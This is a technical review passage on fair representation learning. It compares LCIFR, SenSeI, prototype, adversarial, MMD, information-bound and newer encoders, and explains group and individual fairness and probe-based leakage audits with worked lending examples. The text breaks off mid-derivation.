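# Fair Representation Learning and the Fairness–Utility Frontier: LCIFR and SenSeI Compared

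## What a fair representation is and who relies on it

A fair representation is a learned encoding of data about people, designed to support accurate decisions that don't depend unfairly on protected attributes such as race or gender. A function called the encoder, usually a neural network, turns each person's raw record into a short vector of numbers, which other models use in place of the record. Richard Zemel and co-workers proposed the idea in 2013. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) introduced LCIFR, a method for training an encoder whose fairness can be proved for each person. *SenSeI* (2020) trains an ordinary classifier with a penalty based on a related idea of fairness, so it doesn't produce a representation that others can reuse.

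### One encoder, several teams

Some companies already encode each customer's data once and reuse the result for many tasks. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that the financial company Revolut trained on the histories of 26 million users in 111 countries, including their payments, trades, movements through the app and messages. The encoder served six tasks, among them credit scoring, fraud detection and product recommendation. In the less compute-intensive of its two modes, a team leaves the encoder unchanged and fits a linear model to its output vectors, which typically takes a couple of minutes. The metrics listed for the six tasks all measure predictive performance. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes transaction encoders for predicting credit default, which the Brazilian bank Nubank deployed to more than 100 million users.

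If such a company wants its decisions not to depend on gender, deleting the gender column is not enough, because other columns predict gender. In *Beyond Isolated Clients*, Proshian, Severin and colleagues (2026) predicted gender from a public set of bank transactions. According to *Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery* (2026), the data for each client is just a sequence of relative times, merchant category codes and transaction types. Always guessing the more common gender is right for 55.8% of the 840 test clients. A standard classifier was right for 79.3%, both when it used learned vectors and when it used only a table of which of 184 merchant categories each client had dealt with. Proshian and colleagues used gender only as a benchmark for comparing encoders, and their best variant reached 81.1%.

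Such stand-ins are usually called redundant encodings, and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives them as the reason "fairness through unawareness" does not work. The classic case is redlining, in which lenders refuse loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with ZIP codes, which correlate with ethnicity in the United States.

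### Regulator, producer, consumer

McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, divide the work of fair representation learning among three parties, and most later papers borrow the division. A data regulator oversees fairness and, in LCIFR's version, defines it. A data producer holds the raw records, trains the encoder and shares only its output. A data consumer trains a model on that output. Any such model is called a downstream classifier, and its task may be one nobody anticipated when the producer trained the encoder. In their lending example, the producer is a credit bureau, the consumer is a bank and the regulator is a government authority. The bureau does not need to know which of the bank's customers repaid, and the bank never receives the protected attribute.

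All three may belong to one firm. Ruoss and colleagues describe a company whose teams build models from the same data and may not care about fairness, although the company has to answer for all of them. The company could correct and check each model separately, repeating the work whenever a team starts a new one, or it could correct the vectors the teams use. The reason to correct the vectors is that if a vector $Z$ is statistically independent of a protected attribute $S$, then so is anything a team computes from $Z$ alone, whatever its motives. How close a real encoder comes to independence is a harder question.

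The reason for using a fair representation mostly disappears when there is only one model and one owner. An owner whom everybody trusts with the protected attribute can adjust that model directly, whereas an encoder has to guard against every possible use of its output. McNamara and colleagues call the resulting loss the "cost of mistrust". Cerrato and colleagues reviewed ten years of the field and concluded that separating the two concerns is the only advantage unique to fair representations. They note that neural encoders are hard to interpret and that other kinds of model do as well or better on tabular data.

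*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual sorting of fairness methods into those that change the data, the training or the output. A fair representation changes the data, at least as the consumer sees it, while SenSeI changes the training. Hardt and colleagues change the output by choosing new decision thresholds for each group without altering the trained model. This requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made. An earlier survey that Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite counted 212 publications on changing the training, 123 on the data and 56 on the output.

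### Fairness between groups

Definitions of group fairness compare rates. The simplest, demographic parity (also called statistical parity), asks that a positive decision $\hat{Y}=1$ be equally likely in both groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1)$$

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two sides. Equalized odds, introduced by Hardt and colleagues, requires the same equality separately among people whose true outcome $Y$ is good and among those whose true outcome is bad. As an example, suppose there are four loan applicants and two lenders. The score, between 0 and 1, estimates an applicant's ability to repay.

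| Applicant | Gender | Score | Would repay | Lender 1 | Lender 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | woman | 0.80 | yes | approves | rejects |
| Bea | woman | 0.30 | no | rejects | approves |
| Carl | man | 0.75 | yes | approves | approves |
| Dan | man | 0.35 | no | rejects | rejects |

Both lenders approve half of the women and half of the men, so both have a parity gap of zero. Lender 1 also meets equalized odds, since it approves exactly the applicants who would repay. Lender 2 approves the man who would repay, but among the women it approves the one who would default and rejects the one who would repay. Lender 2 illustrates the first of two flaws that Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work, find in demographic parity. A lender can choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still satisfy parity, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen without malice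 if the lender has little data on one group.

The second flaw is that demographic parity can reduce accuracy. If Bea would repay after all, a lender with perfect foresight would approve both women and one of the two men. Demographic parity forbids this because the approval rates differ by 50 percentage points. Equalized odds always permits perfect prediction, but it relies on the recorded outcome being correct.

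### Fairness between individuals

Neither definition protects a particular person. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed instead that similar people should receive similar treatment, and stated it as an inequality. Let $d(x,y)$ be the distance between two people as regards the task at hand, and let $M(x)$ be the probabilities with which a model gives person $x$ each possible decision. The model is individually fair if, for every pair,

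$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. For a yes-or-no decision $D$ can be the difference between the two approval probabilities, and many authors multiply the right-hand side by a constant $L$ that sets how strict the rule is.

Let the distance between two applicants be the difference between their scores. Ana and Carl are 0.05 apart, and Lender 2 gives them opposite answers, a difference of 1. Lender 2 therefore fails individual fairness at $L=1$, even though it meets demographic parity. Lender 1 also fails at $L=1$, because Carl and Dan are only 0.40 apart and get opposite answers. Lender 1 passes at $L=2.5$, while Lender 2 would need $L=20$. Any rule that jumps from no to yes at a cutoff treats two people on either side of it differently, however close they are. Ben-David, Gourdeau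 and colleagues point out in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (2025) that where people vary continuously, the only yes-or-no rules that satisfy the inequality are those that give everyone the same answer. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by letting the model decide at random, with probabilities that can change gradually. Ben-David and colleagues also explain that the notion is individual because two people are enough to prove a violation, whereas a group rate needs the whole population.

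A model can also satisfy individual fairness but fail parity. Emma and Fay score 0.40 and 0.30, Greg and Hugo score 0.80 and 0.70, and a third lender approves each applicant with a probability equal to their score. The approval probabilities of any two applicants then differ by exactly the distance between them, so the inequality holds at $L=1$. The women's average approval probability is 0.35 and the men's is 0.75, a parity gap of 0.40.

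Dwork and colleagues proved that, when distances never exceed 1, the largest such gap an individually fair model can have equals the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the least average distance one must move the members of one group to match the other. For these four people the earthmover distance is 0.40, so the third lender already has the largest possible gap. For Ana, Bea, Carl and Dan it is 0.05. Individual fairness ensures approximate group parity only when the groups are already similar under the chosen distance.

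The third lender could close its gap by adding 0.20 to each woman's probability and subtracting 0.20 from each man's. Among these four people, the lender would still treat similar applicants similarly. But a man who scored 0.40 would have a 20% chance of approval, while Emma, with the same score, would have a 60% chance. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe this conflict in general terms: a correction that makes unequal outputs independent of group membership has to take group membership into account, so it may give different outputs to people who are similar under the distance.

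Much therefore depends on $d$. Dwork and colleagues wanted it to be public and open to dispute, and suggested that a regulator or civil rights organisation might propose it. They admitted that one of the hardest parts of their scheme was justifying the assumption that such a distance is available.

### Measuring usefulness and paying for fairness

Giving everyone the same decision satisfies the inequality for any distance, and it also satisfies demographic parity, so a fairness score means little without a measure of usefulness. The common measure is accuracy, the share of correct predictions, but it can be high even for a useless model. In the law-school data that Ruoss and colleagues used, 26.3% of the test labels are positive, so a model that always predicts "no" is 73.7% accurate and perfectly fair by both criteria. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive examples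 and the accuracy on negative examples. The same model gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

Most methods that learn fairness during training, whether they train an encoder or a classifier, minimise some form of

$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{fairness loss}$$

The task loss grows with prediction errors, and the fairness loss grows with violations of the chosen definition. Training minimizes the task loss plus the fairness loss multiplied by a fairness weight $\lambda$, which LCIFR calls γ and SenSeI calls ρ. Suppose one model has a task loss of 0.40 and a fairness loss of 0.30, and a second has 0.50 and 0.05. At a weight of 0.1, the totals are 0.43 and 0.505, so the first model is better. At a weight of 1, they are 0.70 and 0.55, so the second is better. The totals are equal at a weight of 0.4. Repeating the training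 at many weights traces a frontier between fairness and usefulness.

Weights from different papers are not directly comparable, because fairness losses come on different scales and the formula for the total loss varies. For example, Cerrato and colleagues write the total as $(1-\gamma)$ times the task loss plus $\gamma$ times the fairness loss, so a $\gamma$ of 0.5 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 1, and a $\gamma$ of 0.9 to a $\lambda$ of 9.

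### The data behind the results

A few datasets recur in this literature. The test sizes below come from Ruoss and colleagues, and the last column gives the accuracy of a model that always predicts the more common label.

| Dataset | One row | Prediction | Test rows | Commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | a person in the 1994 US census | income above $50,000 a year | 15,060 | 75.4% |
| COMPAS | a defendant in Broward County, Florida | reoffending within two years | 1,056 | 55.6% |
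| German Credit | a borrower | good or bad credit risk | 200 | 71.0% |
| Communities and Crime | a US community | violent crime above or below the median | 399 | 50.4% |
| Heritage Health | a patient | ten-year mortality, from an index of illnesses | 43,683 | 68.0% |
| Law School | a law student | passing the bar exam | 17,205 | 73.7% |

Two more datasets consist of text. Bias in Bios holds short online biographies, from which a model predicts each person's occupation, with gender as the protected attribute. Toxic Comments holds online comments that a model classifies as toxic or harmless. The worry is that the model may label a comment toxic merely because it mentions a group, such as gay people or Muslims. In Communities and Crime, each "individual" is a community, so individual fairness means treating similar communities similarly.

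Adult and COMPAS are the most familiar of these datasets and the most criticised. Adult is more than thirty years old, and no institution makes the decision it simulates. Its $50,000 income cutoff is arbitrary. About 11% of the women in the data earn more than that, compared with about 31% of the men. A different cutoff would change both the accuracy and the parity gap, so a ranking of methods at one cutoff may not hold at another.

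Journalists at ProPublica collected the COMPAS data to audit a commercial risk score. They found that the score more often rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk, and white defendants who did reoffend as low risk, which violates equalized odds. The data have a more serious problem when used to train new models, because the label is based on arrests rather than offences. If police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others, the label reflects that difference, and a model that satisfies equalized odds on that label can still be unfair to the people who live there. McNamara and colleagues observe that where past decisions are biased, a measure that ignores the recorded outcome, such as demographic parity, may be more suitable.

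## Training an encoder to hide a protected attribute

An encoder hides a protected attribute $S$ completely when its output $Z$ has the same distribution in both groups, so that $P(Z \mid S=0) = P(Z \mid S=1)$. Every classifier that uses only $Z$ then satisfies demographic parity. An encoder that gives everyone the same vector also meets this condition, so each training method pairs a term that removes group information with at least one term that keeps $Z$ useful. The methods differ mainly in how they measure the distance between the two distributions, which can only be estimated from a sample.

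### Prototypes

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, made the comparison easy by allowing only $K$ possible representations. Each is a prototype, a point $v_k$ in the same space as the records, something like a typical customer. Person $x_n$ belongs to prototype $k$ with probability

$$M_{nk} = \frac{\exp(-d(x_n,v_k))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(-d(x_n,v_j))}, \qquad d(x_n,v_k)=\sum_i \alpha_i (x_{ni}-v_{ki})^2$$

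where $\alpha_i$ is a learned weight for column $i$ of the record. Nearer prototypes get higher probabilities. Training moves the prototypes and adjusts the column weights to minimise

$$L = A_z \sum_{k} \left|M_k^+ - M_k^-\right| + A_x \sum_n \|x_n-\hat{x}_n\|^2 + A_y \sum_n \ell(y_n,\hat{y}_n)$$

The $A_z$ term is the fairness loss, which compares $M_k^+$, the protected group's average probability of belonging to prototype $k$, with $M_k^-$, the average for everyone else. The $A_x$ term measures the error in reconstructing the record from the prototypes as $\hat{x}_n=\sum_k M_{nk}v_k$. In the $A_y$ term, $\ell$ is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true label $y_n$. The prediction is $\hat{y}_n=\sum_k M_{nk}w_k$, where $w_k$ is a learned approval probability for prototype $k$. Zemel and colleagues fixed $A_x$ at 0.01 and tried values from 0.1 to 10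 for the other two weights.

Suppose two prototypes have approval probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Two women belong to the first prototype with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and two men with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6. Both groups average 0.7, so the fairness loss is zero. The women's approval probabilities are 0.82 and 0.50 and the men's are 0.74 and 0.58, so both groups average 0.66. The averages would match for any $w_k$, because the prediction is a weighted sum of the memberships. But a bank that approves everyone above 0.55 would accept one woman and both men. Equal average memberships only protect against consumers whose decisions are linear in the memberships. To protect against every consumer, the producer would have to release one prototype per person, drawn at random with these probabilities, which would lose detail.

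Zemel and colleagues trained an encoder on the Adult dataset to hide gender while predicting income. They then trained a linear model on the template memberships to predict age, which the encoder had never seen. Compared with a model trained on the raw records, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the parity gap fell by more than 97%. The method's main limitation is that it reconstructs every record as a blend of a few templates, which is too crude for images and other complex data.

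### A game against an adversary

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, used ordinary neural networks instead of prototypes and estimated leakage by training another network, the adversary, to predict $S$ from $Z$. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, adapted the method to encoders that third parties reuse. In their notation the problem is

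$$\min_{f,g,k}\;\max_{h}\;\; \alpha L_C + \beta L_{Dec} + \gamma L_{Adv}$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $g$ the task head that predicts the label from $Z$, $k$ a decoder that rebuilds the record from $Z$ and $S$, and $h$ the adversary. $L_C$ is the task loss, $L_{Dec}$ the reconstruction error and $L_{Adv}$ the adversary's score, which rises as its guesses improve. The fairness weight is $\gamma$, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the other two terms. Training alternates between the two sides:

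1. Draw a random batch of records with their group labels, and with task labels if $\alpha$ is above zero.
2. Encode the records, feed the vectors to the task head, decoder and adversary, and compute the total loss.
3. Keep the adversary fixed and change the encoder, task head and decoder by one small step that lowers the total.
4. Keep those three fixed and change the adversary by one small step that raises the total.
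5. Repeat with new batches, then keep the encoder and discard the rest.

Some later methods combine steps 3 and 4 by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the vectors to the adversary unchanged but flips the sign of the correction signal that returns to the encoder, so a single pass trains the adversary to predict the protected attribute and the encoder to hide it.

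Edwards and Storkey scored the adversary by its log loss with the sign reversed. Madras and colleagues argued for a score that treats the groups equally:

$$L_{Adv} = 1 - \text{(error rate in group 0)} - \text{(error rate in group 1)}$$

The adversary's score is one minus the sum of its error rates on men and on women, so an adversary that always guesses "man" scores zero even if 90% of the records come from men. The best possible adversary's score is an upper bound on the parity gap of every yes-or-no classifier that uses $Z$. Suppose a classifier approves 60% of men and 40% of women. An adversary that guesses "man" for everyone approved and "woman" for everyone else is wrong about 40% of each group, so it scores 0.2, which equals the parity gap. The best possible adversary scores at least as much. A similar argument covers equalized odds if the adversary also sees the true outcome. Both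 arguments require the best possible adversary, but training finds only a reasonably good one.

The strongest argument for this method is that its representations can be reused for new tasks. Madras and colleagues trained an encoder on Heritage Health to hide whether a patient was over 70. They set $\alpha$ to zero and kept the decoder, because without the decoder adversarial training tends to remove everything irrelevant to the original label. They then trained ordinary classifiers on $Z$ for ten new tasks, each predicting whether a patient had claimed for a particular condition. The equalized odds gap was about 20% smaller on average than with classifiers trained on the raw data, and on seven of the ten tasks their encoder was the fairest of the five methods compared. Neither an adversary that saw only the original task's predictions nor a fairness penalty on those predictions gave this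 benefit.

### Why the game is hard to train

In step 3 the encoder trains against the current adversary, and making this adversary fail is easier than removing the information. Suppose the encoder outputs a single number $z$, which is +1 for every man and −1 for every woman, and the groups are of equal size. The adversary estimates the probability that someone is a man as $\sigma(2z)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. It gives each man a probability of 0.88, and its log loss is 0.13. If the encoder output 0 for everyone, the information would be gone and the log loss would rise to 0.69, the value for a coin toss. But if the encoder swapped the groups, with −1 for men and +1 for women, the log loss would rise to 2.13. Training therefore favours the swap, after which the adversary is wrong about everyone while $z$ still reveals everyone's gender. A few steps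 later the adversary has learned the reversed rule, and the encoder can swap back, so someone who stopped training just after a swap would wrongly think it had succeeded.

The mutual information $I(Z;S)$ measures how much $Z$ reveals about $S$. It is zero when they are independent and, for two equal groups, at most 0.69 in natural units. Subtracting the adversary's log loss from 0.69 gives a lower bound on $I(Z;S)$. After the swap, the bound is about −1.4, although the true value is 0.69. More generally, adversarial training pushes down this lower bound, which need not reduce $I(Z;S)$ itself.

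Edwards and Storkey point out that the encoder gets a weak training signal if the adversary is too good and an uninformative one if it is too poor. In the example above, the signal for a man at $z=1$ has size 0.24. If the adversary sharpens its rule to $\sigma(10z)$, the signal drops to 0.0005, so the encoder learns almost nothing while the leak is at its worst. This problem was known before 2015. Pitassi and Zemel's 2019 lecture slides, *Approaches to Fair Classification*, say that the first formulation of their fair representation work already alternated between an encoder and an adversary. The slides call that formulation "unstable" and present prototypes as the tractable substitute.

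Edwards and Storkey report that it sometimes helped to pause the adversary when its accuracy rose above about 90%, and the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60%. A more direct fix is to train the encoder to make the adversary uncertain instead of wrong, so that the encoder gains nothing from the swap. The entropy of the adversary's guesses, a measure of their uncertainty, is 0.37 both before and after the swap, and reaches its maximum of 0.69 only at $z=0$. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) develops this idea. With its method on Adult, a classifier recovers the protected attribute 62% of the time, against 65% to 68% for seven earlier methods. About two thirds of the people in Adult are men, so always guessing "man" would do about as well, and the difference is weak evidence of how much information is left. The encoder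 also still trains against one particular adversary.

Another remedy is to keep the adversarial game unchanged and check the resulting encoder. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) trains a candidate encoder on part of the data, then trains a new adversary against the finished candidate. It uses a statistical test on the remaining data to check whether the encoder meets the user's fairness limit with the required confidence, and returns no encoder if the test fails. Holding out data for the test leaves less for training, and the guarantee depends on the new adversary being close to the best one.

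### Matching the two distributions

Other methods replace the adversary with a formula for the distance between the groups. The formula takes the place of $L_{Adv}$ and needs no training of its own. The most common is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For $N$ vectors $z_n$ from one group and $M$ vectors $z'_m$ from the other,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{n,n'} k(z_n,z_{n'}) + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m,m'} k(z'_m,z'_{m'}) - \frac{2}{NM}\sum_{n,m} k(z_n,z'_m)$$

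The kernel $k$ measures how similar two vectors are, so MMD compares the average similarity within each group with the average similarity between groups. With the Gaussian kernel, $k(z,z')=\exp(-\|z-z'\|^2/2b^2)$, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, but its sensitivity to a given difference depends on the bandwidth $b$. Suppose two women both have $z=0.5$ and two men have $z=0$ and $z=1$. With $b=1$, $\text{MMD}^2$ is 0.04, so small that training could easily leave the difference in place. With $b=0.25$, it is 1.23. Madras and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. On Heritage Health, one encoder's MMD was about 300 times smaller than that of an encoder trained without fairness, yet a classifier recovered the age group from either one with 78.7% accuracy.

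The integral probability metric generalises this idea. It is the largest difference between the two groups' averages over a chosen set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions:

$$d_{\mathcal{V}} = \sup_{v\in\mathcal{V}} \left|\, \mathbb{E}[v(Z)\mid S=0] - \mathbb{E}[v(Z)\mid S=1] \,\right|$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains the function a consumer will use, that consumer's parity gap cannot exceed $d_{\mathcal{V}}$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function that satisfies a Lipschitz condition, $d_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the earthmover distance. In *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) instead restricted $\mathcal{V}$ to single sigmoid units $\sigma(\theta^\top z+\mu)$, where $\theta$ is a weight vector and $\mu$ a constant. They proved that the resulting metric is still zero only for identical distributions, and that a small value limits the parity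 gap of several much larger classes of predictor. Training still has to search for the worst function, but only over $\theta$ and $\mu$. Kim and colleagues found this training faster and more stable than training against a deep adversary.

Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, split each vector in two. A learned on-off mask assigns each dimension either to a fair part $Z_f$, which the classifier uses, or to a sensitive part $Z_s$, which it never sees. The loss is

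$$L = L_{task} + L_{comp} + \lambda_1\,\text{HSIC}(Z_f,S) - \lambda_2\,\text{HSIC}(Z_s,S)$$

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is a kernel measure of dependence related to MMD, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. $L_{comp}$ pulls together people with the same label in $Z_f$ and people of the same group in $Z_s$, and the mask assigns each dimension according to whether it separates labels or groups better. The minus sign encourages the encoder to put group information in $Z_s$. FairSplit handles more than two groups and more than two classes, which many competing methods don't. Shkabrii and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the difference between the groups' average outputs for a linear classifier. The bound grows with the square root of HSIC, and one of its factors can be as large as $\sqrt{2}$ divided by the smallest group's share of the population. That is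 about 28 for a group of 5%, so the bound is weakest for small minorities.

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) removes group information without adding a term to the loss. It turns each vector into a long list of random cosine features, computes each group's average, and projects out the directions in which the averages differ. It can do this during training or on a finished encoder, and once it has found the directions, it no longer needs anyone's protected attribute. Because the averages are then equal, a linear classifier on the cleaned features cannot recover the group. This guarantee extends to every classifier under an affine model of how group membership changes the features. Earlier projection methods such as LEACE and QLEACE guarantee protection only against linear and quadratic classifiers, respectively.

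### Bounding the information

A producer who doesn't know what consumers will do with $Z$ would prefer an upper bound on $I(Z;S)$. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* (2021) proves that limiting $I(Z;S)$ limits the parity gap of any decision that uses only $Z$. For two groups of equal size, the gap is at most $\sqrt{2I(Z;S)}$ by Pinsker's inequality. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.10, the producer has to keep $I(Z;S)$ at or below 0.005, less than 1% of its maximum.

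To find an upper bound that training can lower, these methods use an identity. If the encoder sees only the record $X$, then $I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) - I(Z;X\mid S)$. In words, what $Z$ reveals about the group equals what it reveals about the whole record, minus what it reveals about the record to someone who already knows the group. The loss becomes

$$L = L_{task} + \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\right] - \hat{I}(Z;X\mid S)\right)$$

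The encoder now draws $z$ at random from a distribution $q(z\mid x)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far $q(z\mid x)$ is from a fixed reference distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard normal. Its average over people is at least $I(Z;X)$. The bracket subtracts $\hat{I}$, a lower bound on $I(Z;X\mid S)$, from this average, so the result is at least $I(Z;S)$.

A variational autoencoder estimates $\hat{I}$ with a decoder that receives both $Z$ and $S$, so $Z$ doesn't need to encode the group to reconstruct the record. Contrastive methods, including the one in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes*, replace the decoder with a model trained to identify which of several records from the same group produced a given vector. In both cases the bound may be loose, and lowering it can remove useful information along with information about the group.

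Every method above has trouble when group and label nearly coincide in the labelled data, because removing one removes the other. Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, address this by first training the encoder on a second dataset in which the two are not linked, then using it to encode the labelled data. The second dataset needs group labels but no task labels. Their loss also penalises $I(Z;S)$, but they estimate it with an adversary, so the lower-bound problem applies here too.

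### Choosing a method

All of these methods need a group label for the people in the training data, and some also need task labels.

| Method | Task labels for training | Reason to choose it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | yes | easy to inspect | crude, and limited protection if consumers get the memberships |
| Adversary | optional with a decoder | flexible, tested on new tasks | unstable, and a failed adversary proves little |
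| MMD | optional with a decoder | no second network to train | depends on the kernel |
| Sigmoid metric | optional with a decoder | small search, proven limits on the gap | limits cover certain classes of predictor |
| FairSplit | yes | several groups and classes | bound is weak for small groups |
| KINDER | none on a finished encoder | can repair an existing encoder | strongest guarantee needs an assumption |
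| Information bound | optional | covers any consumer | bound may be loose |

Work from 2025 and 2026 makes an adversary harder to justify as the default. A producer with a finished encoder can start with a projection, and one with a single classification task and several groups can try FairSplit. If the tasks are unknown, it still makes sense to use an information bound or an adversary with a decoder, then test the result against classifiers not used in training. Adversaries can work well with careful tuning. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses gradient reversal on a model that adapts to new tables without retraining. At a fairness weight of 25, the area under the curve for recovering the protected attribute was 0.542, where 0.5 is chance. Hiding the group by any method reduces accuracy when the groups' true outcomes differ.

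A company that controls the final classifier may not need to remove sensitive information from the encoder. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, argue that removing all of it is hard and may remove useful information too. They keep the encoder fixed and retrain only the task head, using the averaged vectors of pairs of people who have the same label but belong to different groups. If group labels are missing, they use guesses from a deliberately biased model. The method does not protect against a consumer who trains a new head on the original vectors.

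### Equal groups and similar people

Matching distributions constrains only groups, so, like demographic parity, it doesn't protect similar individuals. Suppose an encoder outputs 1 for Bea and Carl, the applicants Lender 2 approved, and 0 for Ana and Dan. The best adversary scores zero, and the MMD and the mutual information are also zero, even though Ana and Carl have almost the same score and get different representations. The task loss would discourage this encoder because the encoder groups Bea, who would default, with Carl, who would repay, but the fairness loss would not.

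Zemel and colleagues wanted both group and individual fairness, and argued that using one distance function for everybody gives similar people similar memberships. Their final model, however, learns separate column weights for each group. On the Adult dataset, the weight for "never married" differed most between men and women, so a man and a woman with otherwise identical records can get different memberships. The same can happen with the encoders of Madras and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues, because they may take $S$ as an input.

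Barker, Bethell and Kazakov (2025), in *Learning Fairer Representations with FairVIC*, add a term that compares individuals. It penalises the squared difference between the predictions for a person's record and for the same record with the protected attribute flipped. Flipping the gender column leaves marital status and occupation unchanged, so the term only compares records that differ in that one column. Despite the paper's title, both of FairVIC's fairness terms act on the predictions, so they give no protection when a consumer reuses the vectors. On Adult, FairVIC cut the parity gap from 0.217 to 0.009, but the equalized odds gap rose from 0.133 to 0.299.

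## Testing what a representation still reveals

A producer who has trained an encoder to hide a protected attribute still has to check the representation for leakage, the protected information that some classifier can still recover from it. The adversary used in training is a poor test because the encoder learned to defeat that particular network. A probe is a classifier trained to look for leakage. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions drifted away from the true attribute during training, yet a separate probe trained afterwards still recovered the attribute with substantial balanced accuracy.

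### The audit

1. Freeze the encoder and use it to encode people who took no part in its training.
2. Split these people into two parts. On one part, train several kinds of probe to predict the protected attribute, such as a logistic regression, a neural network and a set of decision trees.
3. Score the probes on the other part and compare them with guessing.
4. Run the same probes on the raw records, which shows how much information there was to remove.
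5. Repeat with new random splits, and judge the encoder by its strongest probe.

Many auditors skip part of step 1 and train the probes on the encoder's own training data. This gives them more people to train on, but the results can mislead if the encoder treats new people differently. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) tried both approaches on recommender systems in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* and found insignificant differences on average.

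Guessing in step 3 means always naming the larger group, which is right about two thirds of the time on Adult. Balanced accuracy is easier to interpret because guessing between two groups scores 50% whatever their sizes. Scores also vary more on small test sets. If the groups are equal in size, a probe that does no better than chance will score between 43% and 57% on 95% of test sets with 200 people, the size used for German Credit. With Adult's 15,060 people, the range is 49.2% to 50.8%.

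The choice of probe can decide the result. Suppose an encoder outputs a single number $z$ for each person and the two groups are of equal size. In group 0, $z$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In group 1 the mean is also 0 but the standard deviation is 2. With enough data, logistic regression on $z$ gives everyone a probability of 50%, because the group averages are equal and it finds no slope worth fitting. But extreme values, positive or negative, are more common in group 1. The ratio of the two densities is

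$$\frac{p_1(z)}{p_0(z)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{3z^2/8}$$

which exceeds 1 when $|z|$ is above $\sqrt{(8/3)\ln 2}\approx 1.36$. The rule "group 1 if $|z|$ is above 1.36" is right about 83% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, or 66% overall. No probe can beat it, since it names the likelier group at every value of $z$. A logistic regression that received $z^2$ as a second column would find the same rule.

A bank that used that rule to decide on loans would approve 50% of group 1 and 17% of group 0, a parity gap of 32 percentage points. In general, a probe with balanced accuracy $b$ has a gap of $2b-1$, which is the adversary's score from the previous section, so the best possible probe again sets the upper limit on any consumer's gap. A bank that approved everyone with $z$ above 1.36 would have a gap of 16 points, so the logistic regression's failure did not rule out unfairness even from a single cutoff.

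The same thing happens with real encoders. Shkabrii and colleagues froze their trained models and probed each with a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers. The table gives the probes' balanced accuracy in predicting gender on Adult, where guessing scores 50%, and which of four groups a COMPAS defendant belongs to, where guessing scores 25%.

| Trained model | Adult, linear probe | Adult, network | COMPAS, linear probe | COMPAS, network |
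|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 71.7% | 79.1% | 45.1% | 48.5% |
| Adversarial training | 80.0% | 80.1% | 48.7% | 47.8% |
| FairSplit, fair part | 60.5% | 78.5% | 25.3% | 35.2% |

An auditor with only the linear probe would conclude that FairSplit had removed about half of the recoverable gender information on Adult and all of the group information on COMPAS. But the network recovers gender on Adult almost as easily as it does without any fairness term. At its 78.5% accuracy, a consumer who wanted to discriminate could reach a parity gap of 57 points. The linear probe recovered gender more easily from the adversarially trained model than from the untreated one.

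Switching from a linear probe to a nonlinear one may matter more than adding layers. In *FairNVT* (2026), which adds noise to the representations of image classifiers, deepening the attacking network from 3 to 10 hidden layers raised its accuracy by only about 1%. This result covers one set of models and one kind of probe. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) tested representations of clinical text with a linear probe and a stronger nonlinear one. It cautions that probe accuracy depends on the probe's capacity and gives no guarantee against stronger attackers.

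### Ten years of methods, audited

Cerrato and colleagues ran the most thorough audit of this kind, and they had a theoretical reason to expect leakage. Consider a deterministic network, one that always gives the same vector for the same record, and suppose that it never gives two different records the same vector. The vectors are then only new names for the records. With $H$ for entropy,

$$I(Z;S) = H(Z)-H(Z\mid S) = H(X)-H(X\mid S) = I(X;S)$$

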